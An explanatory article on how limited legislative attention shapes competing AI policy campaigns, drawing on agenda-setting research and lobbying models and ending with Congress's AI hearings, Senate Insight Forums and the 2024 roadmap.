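# Legislative attention as a scarce resource in competing AI policy campaigns

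## Why legislatures can act on only a few issues at a time

Legislative attention is the limited time and effort that a legislature's members, staff, committees and leaders give to an issue. A legislature may vote on almost anything, but its members cannot seriously consider everything in one session, so people who want a law must first compete to have it considered. Political scientists study this competition as agenda setting.

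Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, members of the US Congress and state legislatures have proposed laws on many AI issues, including children's use of chatbots, faked images, automated hiring, the electricity that data centers use, and severe risks from the most capable AI models. AI developers, investors and their trade groups run what can loosely be called an industry campaign, though they do not all want the same rules. A safety campaign presses for binding rules on severe risks from advanced AI. Child-safety groups, unions and civil-rights organizations have their own aims. All of them need time from the same committee chairs and floor leaders. Advocates often say that attention to one of these issues "crowds out" another, meaning that the other gets less attention than it would have otherwise, but they seldom measure this effect.

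### Many issues in committee, few on the floor

The standard account of why legislatures can act on only a few issues at a time comes from the American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner. They started from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people make decisions with limited time and attention, so they deal with whatever is in front of them and leave the rest. Simon also distinguished between parallel processing, in which different parts of an organization handle different issues simultaneously, and serial processing, in which the organization takes up issues one after another, or at most a few together.

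Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) write in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that small communities of specialists in American government are handling thousands of issues at any moment. One such community might consist of a subcommittee's members and staff, the officials who run a program, and the lobbyists and academics who follow it. These communities can work at the same time without interfering with one another. Congress as a whole cannot do this, and neither can a president acting in public. They fight over prominent issues and settle them one or a very few at a time.

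In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, Lewallen calls the move from many issues to one the "serial shift" and looks for its effects in committees. When a congressional committee sends a bill onward, it writes a report, and any member who disagrees may attach separate views. Lewallen found that topics with more disagreement at the decision stage also drew more of these views. The link was short-lived, and clearest in the environment, international affairs, and science and technology. Lewallen attributes it to chairs turning to contentious issues they had been avoiding, or breaking their committee's norms and so provoking a fight. If that is right, the choice of what to decide next also affects what committees work on.

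The two modes of work also explain why policy tends to move in jumps. While specialists control an issue, they bargain with people they know, and policy shifts a little each year. Outsiders may complain for a long time without effect. Then something brings the issue before the whole Congress, where members with no stake in the old bargain take an interest. Press coverage prompts hearings, the hearings produce more coverage, and a large change can pass quickly. Afterwards the issue returns to the specialists, often with a new agency or program in place. Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern of long stability and sudden change punctuated equilibrium.

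Baumgartner and colleagues use crime as an example. The federal government played a modest part in criminal justice until the late 1960s. Then crime stories in the *New York Times*, the share of Americans naming crime as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on crime all rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three trends then stopped moving together. Baumgartner and colleagues do not say which of them rose first. Crime was also rising at the time, and there were riots in American cities, so it is hard to attribute the law and the spending to attention alone.

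Federal spending provides broader evidence. If officials responded in proportion to many separate signals about the world, year-to-year changes in spending would follow a bell curve. Baumgartner and colleagues plotted the changes in sixty categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2003 and found many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and far more huge ones than a bell curve predicts, including some above 160 percent. This is good evidence that governments underreact and then overreact, but weaker evidence of why. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, also attribute the pattern to rules requiring large majorities and agreement among several institutions, which hold back change until the pressure is intense. Such rules would produce much the same pattern of spending changes as limited attention.

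The same book's most important claim for competing campaigns is that attention to one problem nearly always uses up space on the agenda, so officials end up ranking problems without meaning to. A warning that would prompt a law in a quiet year may prompt no action when the agenda is crowded. Jones and Baumgartner describe a limit on capacity and write that this crowding can occur, but it takes separate evidence to show that any particular issue pushed out another.

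### Agendas, windows and the attention cycle

The public agenda is the set of issues that voters and the press are discussing. The decision agenda is the much shorter list of proposals on which a legislature is about to act. The political scientist John Kingdon, who defined the decision agenda, placed between the two the subjects that officials take seriously but are not yet ready to settle. A topic can get heavy press coverage and appear in hundreds of bills while no proposal about it is on the decision agenda.

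Kingdon's 1984 account of how proposals reach the legislative agenda is still the most widely used. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarizes it as three things that develop more or less independently: attention to a problem, work on possible solutions, and the political circumstances that make officials willing to act. A policy window is the short period when all three line up. Most windows close before anyone has used them, partly because attention can shift to a new problem almost overnight, while specialists need years to develop an affordable, workable proposal they can accept. Sensible advocates therefore write the solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon called people who invest in this approach "policy entrepreneurs."

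An election, a change in the national mood or a focusing event (a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue up the agenda) can open a policy window. Focusing events don't do this reliably. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, cites Thomas Birkland's finding that their effect depends on how clear the causes and harms are and on whether organized groups are ready to use the moment. Signé also describes a later refinement that splits Kingdon's window in two. In the agenda window, advocates join a problem to a proposal. In the decision window, they have to get that proposal adopted despite the party balance and people who can veto it. Many campaigns manage only the first step. According to a summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, windows close when a crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single alternative emerges. Groups that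 agree on a problem but back rival bills risk closing the window for the last of these reasons.

One shortcut is to attach a proposal to a bill that members expect to pass, known as a legislative vehicle. The annual defense bill in Congress is the usual example. The attached proposal needs no floor time of its own, but its backers need the consent of whoever controls the vehicle. Cairney and Zahariadis note that once a major bill looks likely to pass, many other people want to attach their proposals too.

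The economist Anthony Downs described the public's side of this in a 1972 essay, "Up and Down with Ecology". Downs divided the issue-attention cycle into five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Often after some dramatic event, people notice the problem and feel confident that society can solve it.
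3. **Realizing the cost of significant progress.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and would require sacrifices from large groups, some of whom benefit from things as they are.
4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.** Some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened, and others are simply bored. As Simonpoli (2023) notes in a summary of the essay, some other issue is by then usually entering stage two, with a fresher claim on the public.
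5. **Post-problem.** The issue sits in a long limbo, with occasional spasms of interest.

Downs thought that only some issues follow this path. The likely ones harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough in themselves to hold an audience.

Downs based the cycle on observation and did not measure it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tried to test it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where they could compare the years before and after a peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. Interest fades, but the agencies set up in the meantime keep their budgets, staff and clients. The test is imprecise because reorganizations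 are a rough proxy for attention and decades are long units. Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never made clear whether government acts before or after people discover the cost of solving a problem. The timing matters greatly to a campaign because a law passed while the public is enthusiastic can remain in force after interest fades, but a bill postponed until stage four may never get another chance.

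### The path of a bill and its gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a person or body that decides whether a proposal moves on. Bills go through several gatekeepers, and each must ration a different kind of time.

The first limit is the sponsor's capacity. A member with an idea for a bill needs legal text, and in Congress that usually means waiting for the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft for all members. The member's own aides typically cover several subjects each. Sponsors therefore have to choose which bills to pursue, and some states also cap the number they can introduce. Colorado normally allows each legislator five bills a session.

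A bill next goes to a committee. In Congress, the committee chair decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. Most bills stop at this point without a vote, and the chair does not have to explain why. Colorado's constitution, by contrast, gives every bill a committee hearing, so the leaders who choose the bill's committee have more of the power.

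In many states a bill that costs money must then pass a fiscal committee. California's appropriations committees put the more expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decide hundreds of them in one rapid hearing, after the chair and chamber leaders have settled most outcomes in private. A bill can fail without public debate about its merits. Congress has no close equivalent for ordinary bills, although an unfavorable estimate from the Congressional Budget Office can lose a sponsor votes.

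Floor time, meaning time before the full chamber, is the tightest constraint. In the House of Representatives, the majority's leaders choose what comes up, and the Rules Committee sets the terms of debate. In the Senate, the majority leader schedules bills, but any one senator can refuse to let a bill through quickly. Ending debate then requires 60 votes out of 100, with a day's wait before the vote and up to 30 more hours after it. The leader may have to go through this process twice, first to take the bill up and then to pass it. A single contested bill can easily take a week or more that the leader could have spent on nominations or the budget.

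The second chamber repeats most of these steps. Both chambers must then agree on identical text. A few chairs and leaders make that decision, and any of them may prefer no bill to the other chamber's version. The bill then goes to the president or governor. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. California's governor has about a month to decide on the many hundreds of bills that arrive when a session closes. If Congress doesn't finish a bill within its two-year term, the sponsor has to start over.

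A bill needs the consent of every gatekeeper to become law, so any one of them can block it. In a state like California, it must get through about nine decisions: the sponsor's, three in each chamber, the agreement between chambers, and the governor's signature. If, for illustration, each had a 90 percent chance of going well, independently of the others, the bill would become law only 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Real gatekeepers talk to one another, so their decisions aren't independent and the true odds differ. There are also ways around most gatekeepers. A majority of U.S. House members can sign a petition to pull a bill out of committee, and two thirds of both chambers can override a veto, but these routes take more work from more people than getting the gatekeeper's consent.

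This arrangement favors whichever side wants to keep current law. AI companies benefit when they oppose new rules, and safety groups and state officials benefit when they defend an existing state law against repeal or preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The advantage is smaller when a clause is attached to a bill that is likely to pass, such as the defense bill, because the clause's opponents are unlikely to defeat the whole bill and have to persuade its negotiators to remove the clause.

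### What counts as attention, and how to measure it

Attention is different from support. A chair may hold a hearing to expose a bill's faults, and a bill that a comfortable majority supports may never come up.

Attention also differs from salience, the importance that voters attach to an issue. An essay in the collection by Baumgartner and colleagues compares the share of Americans who named a topic as the nation's most important problem with the number of bills on that topic, year by year from 1947. The correlation was 0.65 for economics, 0.02 for civil rights, and negative for welfare. On AI, Signé reports a study by Schiff which found that public discussion on social media led policymakers' attention only when it concerned the economic side of AI, not its ethics.

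Expertise is also distinct from attention. Jones and Baumgartner stress that American policymakers are swamped with information and that their difficulty is sorting it. An excellent briefing can leave a committee better informed about an issue without making the issue a higher priority.

Researchers cannot observe attention directly, so they count what it leaves behind.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
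|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | Members' interest, or their wish to show it | Any effort after filing; near-copies inflate the count |
| Hearings | Committee time | Purpose and depth; private negotiation |
| Mentions in speeches or the record | Which topics members talk about | Whether anyone is working on a proposal |
| Floor hours | The scarcest time | Work in committee; deals that make debate unnecessary |
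| Enactments | Proposals that cleared every gate | Failed bills that took months; clauses inside larger laws |

The number of AI bills is the weakest of these measures of legislative attention. The datasets that Baumgartner and colleagues describe contain about 379,000 bills introduced in Congress from 1947 to 2000, more than 70,000 hearings over the same years, and 17,044 statutes from 1948 to 2002. There were roughly 22 bills for every statute. Introducing a bill takes only some drafting and a signature, and a sponsor may do it to please a group or to be associated with an issue, with no plan to push further. Counting statutes misleads in the other direction, by understating attention. An important AI clause buried in a defense bill may add nothing to the count, while a statute renaming a post office adds one.

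Crowding out is even harder to measure, because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Changes in each subject's share of hearings can be misleading. If a committee that holds 100 hearings a year adds 10 on AI, every other subject's share falls by about a tenth, even though none has lost a hearing. To show displacement, a researcher needs evidence that something else got less attention, such as a chair canceling a markup, staff moving to another bill, or a leader choosing between two proposals for the same week.

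### Whether legislatures can make more room

One objection is that a legislature can expand this capacity by creating a committee, hiring staff, sitting for longer, or handing the details to an agency. Congress already handles thousands of issues in these ways. Jones, Baumgartner and de la Mare (2005), in *The Supply of Information and the Size of Government*, argue that committees with overlapping jurisdictions bring in more information than a single committee with a monopoly would, because rival sources have reason to speak up.

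The objection holds for work that can be done in parallel, but much less for work that must be done serially. A new AI subcommittee can hold more hearings, but it does not give the Senate any more floor hours. It might even add to the issues waiting for floor time, since Jones and colleagues also find that more information from committees leads to larger government, which they attribute to lawmakers noticing more problems. They add that more competing sources make the final choices harder. Delegation also takes up Congress's attention, because members must first pass the statute that gives an agency its powers and then supervise officials who know far more about the subject than they do.

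Legislatures can bundle a hundred provisions into one large bill and pass them with a single vote, so the number of votes doesn't strictly limit how many issues they can settle. But when they do this, a few negotiators make most of the decisions, and most members give any one provision very little thought.

Limited time barely affects bills that face little opposition. The House can suspend its ordinary rules by a two-thirds vote, and the Senate can pass a bill in moments if no senator objects. In 2025 the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the Senate without objection and the House by 409 to 2. Legislatures are short mainly of time to work through conflict, and a bill that major AI companies are fighting takes a lot of it. Leaders who want a bill badly enough can find some of that time by canceling a recess or dropping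 other business. So when a leader says there was no time for a proposal, that may be true, or it may be a polite way of saying that the votes or the will were lacking, and outsiders often can't easily tell which.

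## How lobbying changes what legislators attend to

When leaders can bring only a few proposals to a decision, a lobbyist can change policy without changing anyone's mind. Getting one proposal considered sooner may be enough, and another may then never reach a decision. Scholars disagree about whether this helps or harms the public. Christopher Cotton, an economist at Queen's University in Canada, has produced a formal model on each side. In one, written with Arnaud Dellis, honest research by a lobby group leaves the public worse off. In the other, a policymaker sells attention to the highest bidders and ends up choosing the best policy available.

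### How honest evidence can do harm

In *Informational lobbying and agenda distortion*, Cotton and Dellis (2015) model lobbying without the features usually thought to make it harmful. Nobody gives the policymaker money, lobbyists cannot lie or hide what they learn, and the policymaker wants the same policies as the public. But the policymaker can carry out only one of two reforms, and learning about either takes personal effort.

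In their worked example, issue 1 can be thought of as a bridge and issue 2 as a sports arena, both of which they mention as possible projects. The right decision is to build a project if it is worthwhile and not to build it otherwise. The public gets 3 points if the policymaker decides correctly about the bridge and 1 point for the arena. Each project is worthwhile with probability 2/5, and at the start nobody knows whether either one is.

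Each project also has an interest group that gains 1 if the policymaker builds it, regardless of its merits. Lobbying here means only that a group pays 1/3 for a study that reveals the truth about its project to everyone. The two groups decide simultaneously whether to lobby. The policymaker sees any results, can then research either project at a cost of 1 each, and then chooses what to build.

Suppose first that there are no lobby groups. A policymaker who does no research should build nothing, since each project is more likely than not to be a mistake. The expected payoff is then 3 × 3/5 + 3/5 = 12/5. Researching the bridge guarantees the right decision about it and raises the expected payoff to 3 + 3/5 − 1 = 13/5. Researching the arena is never worthwhile, because the effort lowers the policymaker's payoff by 1 and improves the outcome by at most 2/5. So the policymaker researches the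 bridge, builds it if it is worthwhile, and ignores the arena. The public's expected welfare is 18/5, because the policymaker's research effort doesn't reduce it.

Now suppose there are interest groups, and only the arena's group pays for a study. If the study shows that the arena is worthwhile, building the bridge would mean giving up a good arena, so finding out that the bridge is worthwhile gains only 2 points instead of 3. The probability that the bridge is worthwhile is 2/5, so researching it is worth 2 × 2/5 = 4/5, which is less than the 1 point it takes. The policymaker therefore builds the arena without looking into the bridge. If the study shows that the arena is a bad idea, researching the bridge is again worth 3 × 2/5 = 6/5, and the policymaker does it.

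The arena's group has good reason to pay, because it spends 1/3 for a 2/5 chance of getting its project, an expected net gain of 1/15. If it did nothing, the policymaker would never build the arena and the group would gain nothing.

The bridge's group stays silent, even though its project is about to lose its place, because it does better by leaving the research to the policymaker than by paying for a study. If it does nothing, it still gets the bridge when the arena study is unfavorable (probability 3/5) and the policymaker's own research on the bridge is favorable (2/5), which gives it a 6/25 chance, or 0.24. If it pays for a study, the policymaker will know the truth about both projects and will always prefer a good bridge to a good arena, so its chance rises to 2/5. Subtracting the study's cost of 1/3 leaves 1/15, or about 0.07.

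| | No lobbying | Arena's group lobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision on the bridge | 100% | 84% |
| Right decision on the arena | 60% | 100% |
| Public welfare | 18/5 = 3.60 | 88/25 = 3.52 |
| Policymaker's average research cost | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Policymaker's own payoff | 2.60 | 2.92 |

Lobbying makes the policymaker's mistakes less frequent but more serious. Without lobbying, the policymaker fails to build a worthwhile arena 24 percent of the time, when the bridge is a bad idea, and each such mistake lowers public welfare by 1 point. With lobbying, the policymaker builds the arena when the bridge is also worthwhile. This happens 16 percent of the time and lowers welfare by 2 points. Overall, lobbying reduces public welfare slightly, by about 2 percent.

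### What the harm depends on

In this model, honest lobbying can make policy worse only if the policymaker cannot carry out both reforms and is able to do independent research. The first assumption resembles the serial processing that limits a whole legislature. The second fits Congress, which has its own staff, hearings and research agencies.

The harm also occurs only within fairly narrow ranges of numbers. With everything else in the example unchanged, the bridge must be between 2.5 and 3.5 times as important as the arena. If a study cost each group 0.16 or less, both would pay for one and the policymaker would know everything, so the harm would disappear. Lowering the cost for only one group may not remove it. In an appendix, Cotton and Dellis let the costs differ, to represent a concentrated interest that raises money easily and a diffuse one that does not. When the group on the lesser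 issue has the lower cost, lobbying can do harm in situations where it would not if the costs were equal.

Timing is a more serious weakness. The bridge's group stays silent because it has to decide before it knows whether its rival has succeeded. If it could wait, it would see that the arena study was favorable and that silence would now gain it nothing, so it would pay for its own study and the harm would disappear. Cotton and Dellis acknowledge that their result fails if the group on the less important issue moves first. They think simultaneous moves are realistic when an election is near or research takes a long time. A campaign with months to watch its rivals has less reason to be caught unprepared, but one that notices a rival bill in the last week of a session may be unable to respond.

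Whether lobbying is harmful in this example also depends on whose costs are counted. Lobbying raises the policymaker's payoff from 2.60 to 2.92 because the arena's group does some of the research. If taxpayers fund the policymaker's research time, the saving is arguably theirs too, which would make the result less troubling. Cotton and Dellis accept that lobbying cannot be harmful if welfare includes the policymaker's research costs but not the groups' costs.

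Lobbying can also do harm when the issues are equally important but one reform is more promising. Suppose that the bridge is worthwhile with probability 0.8 and the arena with probability 0.6, that each counts for 1 point, and that research lowers the policymaker's payoff by 0.22. Without lobbying, the policymaker researches the bridge and, if it turns out badly, the arena as well. If the arena's supporters provide a study, the policymaker does no research, builds the arena if the study is favorable, and otherwise builds the bridge because it is probably worthwhile. Public welfare falls from 1.52 to 1.44. This kind of harm still occurs when the groups move one after the other. The example also shows why a group might lobby someone who already thinks its proposal is probably a good idea, because that person may still put another proposal first.

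### Selling attention to the highest bidder

In *Competing for Attention*, Cotton (2015) argues that selling access to politicians, which campaign-finance reformers usually regard as corrupt, can lead to good policy. In Cotton's model, each group knows how good its own proposal is, but the policymaker does not and has time to review only one. Every group makes a nonrefundable payment, and the policymaker reviews the proposal of the group that paid the most, which reveals how good that proposal is. The policymaker then adopts whichever proposal looks best, which may be one that nobody reviewed.

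In equilibrium, groups with better proposals pay more. A group with a weak proposal gains nothing by outbidding the others, because the policymaker would review the proposal and see that it is weak. If a group with a strong proposal pays too little, its proposal goes unreviewed and the policymaker takes the low payment as a sign of weakness. The policymaker can therefore infer the quality of every proposal from the payments and choose the best one.

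There are many such equilibria. In the one with the highest payments, a group with a proposal of quality q pays vF(q)ⁿ⁻¹, where v is the value of adoption to the group, n is the number of groups, and F(q)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the proposal is better than all the others. Suppose two groups each value adoption at $100,000, and quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A group with a proposal of quality 0.6 then pays $60,000. If the other group pays $45,000, the policymaker can infer, without reading its proposal, that the quality is 0.45.

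Payments are informative only if the policymaker might review the proposals. If the policymaker reviewed nothing but still trusted the payments, every group would pay as if its proposal were perfect. The policymaker would then learn nothing from the payments, and in equilibrium no group would pay. A fixed price for a meeting works less well than an auction, because the policymaker learns only whether each proposal is good enough for its group to pay.

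Differences in wealth make payments harder to interpret. A large payment might mean that the proposal is excellent, that the group has a lot at stake, or that it has plenty of money. Cotton finds that ranking groups by what they pay can still work if the differences between them are small. Large differences cause trouble when the policymaker adopts some proposals without reviewing them, as legislators often do, because a rich group can then overpay to make a mediocre proposal look good.

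The remedy is a handicapped contest, in which the policymaker expects more money from richer groups. Suppose adoption is worth $100,000 to one group and only $20,000 to the other. The policymaker divides each group's payment by what adoption is worth to that group. A payment of $60,000 from the rich group scores 0.6 and a payment of $14,000 from the poor one scores 0.7, so the poor group gets the review. Rich groups pay more on average, but they are no more likely to get the outcome they want.

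To set the handicaps, the policymaker must know how much adoption is worth to each group and how easily each can raise money. If the policymaker can't observe this, Cotton expects payments to become a noisy signal, so that the policymaker fully understands only the proposals they review. Spending limits also blur the signal, because the policymaker can't rank several groups with good proposals if they all pay the maximum. Cotton leaves the full analysis of both problems to later research. "Quality" in the model means whatever the policymaker cares about, which might be the good of constituents or the chance of reelection. If it is reelection, a contest that works perfectly selects the proposals that best help the politician stay in office.

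The two models produce opposite results largely because they make different assumptions about what the groups know at the start. In the contest, each group knows the quality of its own proposal, so the policymaker can infer something about that quality from what the group pays. In the bridge example, the groups know as little as the policymaker, who therefore learns nothing about the bridge when its group stays silent. AI policy has elements of both situations. Developers know more than legislators do about what a rule would cost them, but nobody reliably knows how likely severe harms from advanced AI are.

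### Lobbying as help for allies

The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff doubt that campaign contributions buy much of a legislator's time, because the sums are so small. They point out that the typical contribution from a political action committee (PAC), an organization that collects and gives campaign money, was well under $1,000 and far below the legal limit. They also cite an estimate that farm PACs won votes on the 1985 and 1990 farm bills by giving only $180 and $130 more, respectively. The idea that contributions buy attention also does not explain why think tanks with no campaign money get meetings, or why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them.

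In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) explain lobbying as a legislative subsidy, meaning research, drafting and other help that lobbyists give to like-minded legislators. Legislators care about several issues and have too little staff time for all of them. A lobbyist specializes in a few issues and can summarize a technical report, count likely votes or draft an amendment much faster than a busy office can. In their account, this help lets the legislator get more done on the lobbyist's issue without changing the legislator's opinions.

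How a lobbyist's help affects an office's other issues depends on the kind of help. Suppose an office spends a fifth of its time on AI, and a lobbyist writes a speech that would have taken its staff ten hours. In the model, the office puts about two of the saved hours into AI and eight into everything else, so its other issues get more attention than before.

Hall and Deardorff think that lobbying is usually closer to a matching grant, because the lobbyist's help is useful only if the office contributes its own work. For example, a legislator who likes an idea for an amendment may tell an aide to drop everything and work on it with the lobbyist, so the aide's other work has to wait. Lobbying can therefore directly crowd out other work inside a single office, long before any fight over floor time. However, they add in a footnote that other issues may gain or lose under a matching grant, depending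 on how willing the legislator is to trade progress on one issue for progress on another.

Hall and Deardorff's model predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those who can get the most done with the help, such as committee chairs and majority leaders, and will largely leave opponents and undecided members alone. Groups without campaign money should still gain access if they have useful research and a good reputation. The model fits what earlier researchers had observed about lobbying, but Hall and Deardorff designed it to explain those observations, so the fit is not an independent test. They accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' minds, though they think the conditions for it are uncommon.

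Hall and Miler (2021) extend the idea to federal agencies. Legislators have little capacity and weak incentives to challenge an agency's decision, so lobbyists subsidize those inclined to do so. Because intervening takes effort, it also signals to the agency that an investigation or sanction could follow if it doesn't respond.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same theory, according to a summary by Matt Yglesias in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011). Legislators arrive in Washington caring about several causes. They get plenty of help with the causes that wealthy interests share and little with the others, so they gradually spend more of their time on the former, without anyone taking a bribe or changing position. On this view, a legislator who cares equally about AI safety and faster data-center construction may end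 up working mostly on whichever comes with better staff support.

### What happened on 98 issues in Washington

Most studies of lobbying look at famous fights or recorded votes, so they miss the many proposals that get little notice and never reach a vote. The best field evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues. They drew organizations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. The answers ranged from prominent issues, such as permanent normal trade relations with China, to obscure ones, such as how much Medicaid pays clinical social workers in nursing facilities.

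The study covered 98 issues between 1999 and 2002. On each issue, the researchers grouped advocates who wanted the same outcome into a "side," whether or not they worked together. There were 214 sides and 2,221 major advocates, about 40 percent of whom were government officials. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people and followed the issues for about four years.

According to the Chicago Reference description of Baumgartner and colleagues' book, 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Baumgartner and colleagues found that one of the best single predictors of success was whether a side was defending the existing policy. In an earlier paper on the same issues, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) reported that supporters of the status quo also engaged in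 far fewer activities than challengers did.

Money can still matter. Corporations, trade associations and professional associations each spent about $1 million on lobbying on average, while citizens' groups spent less than a fifth of that. Businesses had more than twice as many allies among party leaders and White House officials as citizens' groups did, though citizens' groups did better with ordinary members of Congress. Leaders and committee chairs control the agenda, so having allies among them is valuable to a group that wants attention.

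Such advantages may not show up in the results, partly because big spending by one side often draws opponents with money of their own. The status quo also includes what wealthy groups won in earlier policy fights, so a business that successfully defends an existing law may be protecting something it paid for years before. This second reason applies less to AI, because few AI laws existed in 2023 and there had been few earlier fights to win.

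A more basic limitation for studying attention is that the sample included only issues on which some organization was already lobbying. The study can compare opposing sides on those issues, but it cannot show how many problems were left out because nobody could afford a lobbyist. According to a Cato Institute review, the book argues that money guarantees a chance to compete even if it does not bring victory, and that the concerns of the poor are missing from Congress's agenda. Money could therefore have a large effect on which issues Congress considers and a small effect on who wins once it considers them.

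The Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, replied with *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), which tries to reconcile the study with the political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that the positions of major interest groups do affect which policies the government adopts. It argues that total spending on the two sides tends to cancel out, while a few entrenched groups at the top keep their influence. If so, whether one of those groups has joined a campaign predicts its prospects better than the campaign's budget does.

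The data are also old. The interviews predate super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) still cites the book as large-scale evidence that policy is hard to change despite intense lobbying. The review lists payments for access, agenda distortion and legislative subsidies as accounts of lobbying when policymakers are short of time, without choosing among them.

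### Predictions for a rich campaign and a poor one

Suppose two campaigns want time from the same committee, and one has ten times as much money as the other. The four accounts predict different outcomes.

| Account | What extra money does for the richer campaign | Position of the poorer campaign | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda distortion | Pays for evidence that moves its issue ahead, even if the issue matters less | Loses its place if it relies on legislators to do their own research | Legislators keep studying the more important issue, or the poorer campaign answers in time |
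| Contest for attention | Little, if legislators allow for its wealth; otherwise it can make weak proposals look strong | Gets a hearing with a modest effort if its proposal is good | Access follows spending however good or bad the proposals are |
| Legislative subsidy | Lets its allies do more work on more bills | Can still help a few committed allies with research and drafting | Lobbyists concentrate on opponents and undecided members |
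| Status quo advantage | Little, unless it is defending current law | Has good odds if it is defending current law | Richer campaigns regularly change the law over organized opposition |

Cotton's two models describe groups that compete for a place on the agenda with different proposals. They are less useful when an industry campaign and a safety campaign are fighting over the same bill, and one side wants the committee to spend time on it while the other would be happy if the committee ran out of time. Even without better evidence, the opponent can raise enough questions to make the bill time-consuming, and the chair may turn to something easier.

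When a wealthy campaign defeats a proposed rule, it is hard to tell whether its money helped or whether it won because it was defending current law. Cases in which the wealthier side wants new legislation are more revealing. Federal preemption of state AI laws is the clearest example, because the developers and investors who favor it need Congress to act. The 98-issue study suggests that opponents of preemption would usually succeed, even with much less money. The subsidy theory implies that the industry's allies in Congress would be well supplied with drafts and arguments and would keep trying, but that few members would change their minds.

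Election spending, which became a large part of AI politics in 2026, fits none of these accounts well. A group that pays for advertisements against a legislator is not buying a meeting, supplying research or helping an ally with legislative work. Other legislators may see the advertisements and decide to leave the issue alone, which would reduce the attention it gets.

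## Congress after ChatGPT, 2023–2024: many hearings, few laws

Members of Congress were discussing AI well before ChatGPT. In 2019 and 2020 they mentioned it in the Congressional Record more than three times as often as in the two years before, according to *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). But they gave it little committee time. Only 18 witnesses appeared at AI hearings in 2022, according to HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the number of witnesses rose to 131 in 2023.

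### The Altman hearing and the Insight Forums

The best-known of the 2023 hearings took place on May 16, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Blumenthal opened it with a recording of an AI copy of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could take a license away. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an outline of a licensing system in September, but no committee voted on it as a bill.

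Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had meanwhile started a separate process, which was unusually promising for AI legislation because he controlled the Senate's floor schedule. According to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), Schumer argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough and announced a series of "AI Insight Forums", co-hosted by Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. Nine forums took place between September 13 and December 6, 2023.

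The first forum excluded the press and the public. VentureBeat quoted Schumer as saying he wanted experts to talk to one another while senators and staff "just listen." Axios (2023) reported that senators other than the hosts would not be able to make remarks or ask questions. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* noted that some of those senators objected. The format had a reasonable purpose, because senators at public hearings often use their few minutes to make a speech, and experts from rival camps rarely get to argue directly.

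The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later published a list of participants with 31 names for the first forum. Fifteen worked for technology companies, among them Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Three led unions and three came from civil-rights organizations. Later forums had a different mix, and more than 150 experts took part across all the forums. By Miller's count, 13 of the 127 attendees at the first seven forums represented unions.

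The safety campaign's main chance to be heard was the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios." Schumer first gave each of the 17 participants thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)," the probability they put on catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organization, gave a double-digit percentage. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because he said the outcome depends on what people decide. Russell also told Miller that the participants who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

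More than 60 senators attended the first forum. Not counting the hosts, Miller recorded two senators at the eighth and five at the ninth, which covered national security. Celebrity guests explain some of the early turnout, and staff kept coming, but within three months most senators had stopped attending.

### What the two chambers produced

According to Miller, Rounds told reporters after the last forum that the committees should take over and decide which parts of the subject they wanted. In May 2024, the working group published its conclusions as a 31-page "roadmap" that contained no bill. Most of its recommendations "encourage" the relevant committees to "consider," "explore" or "review" something.

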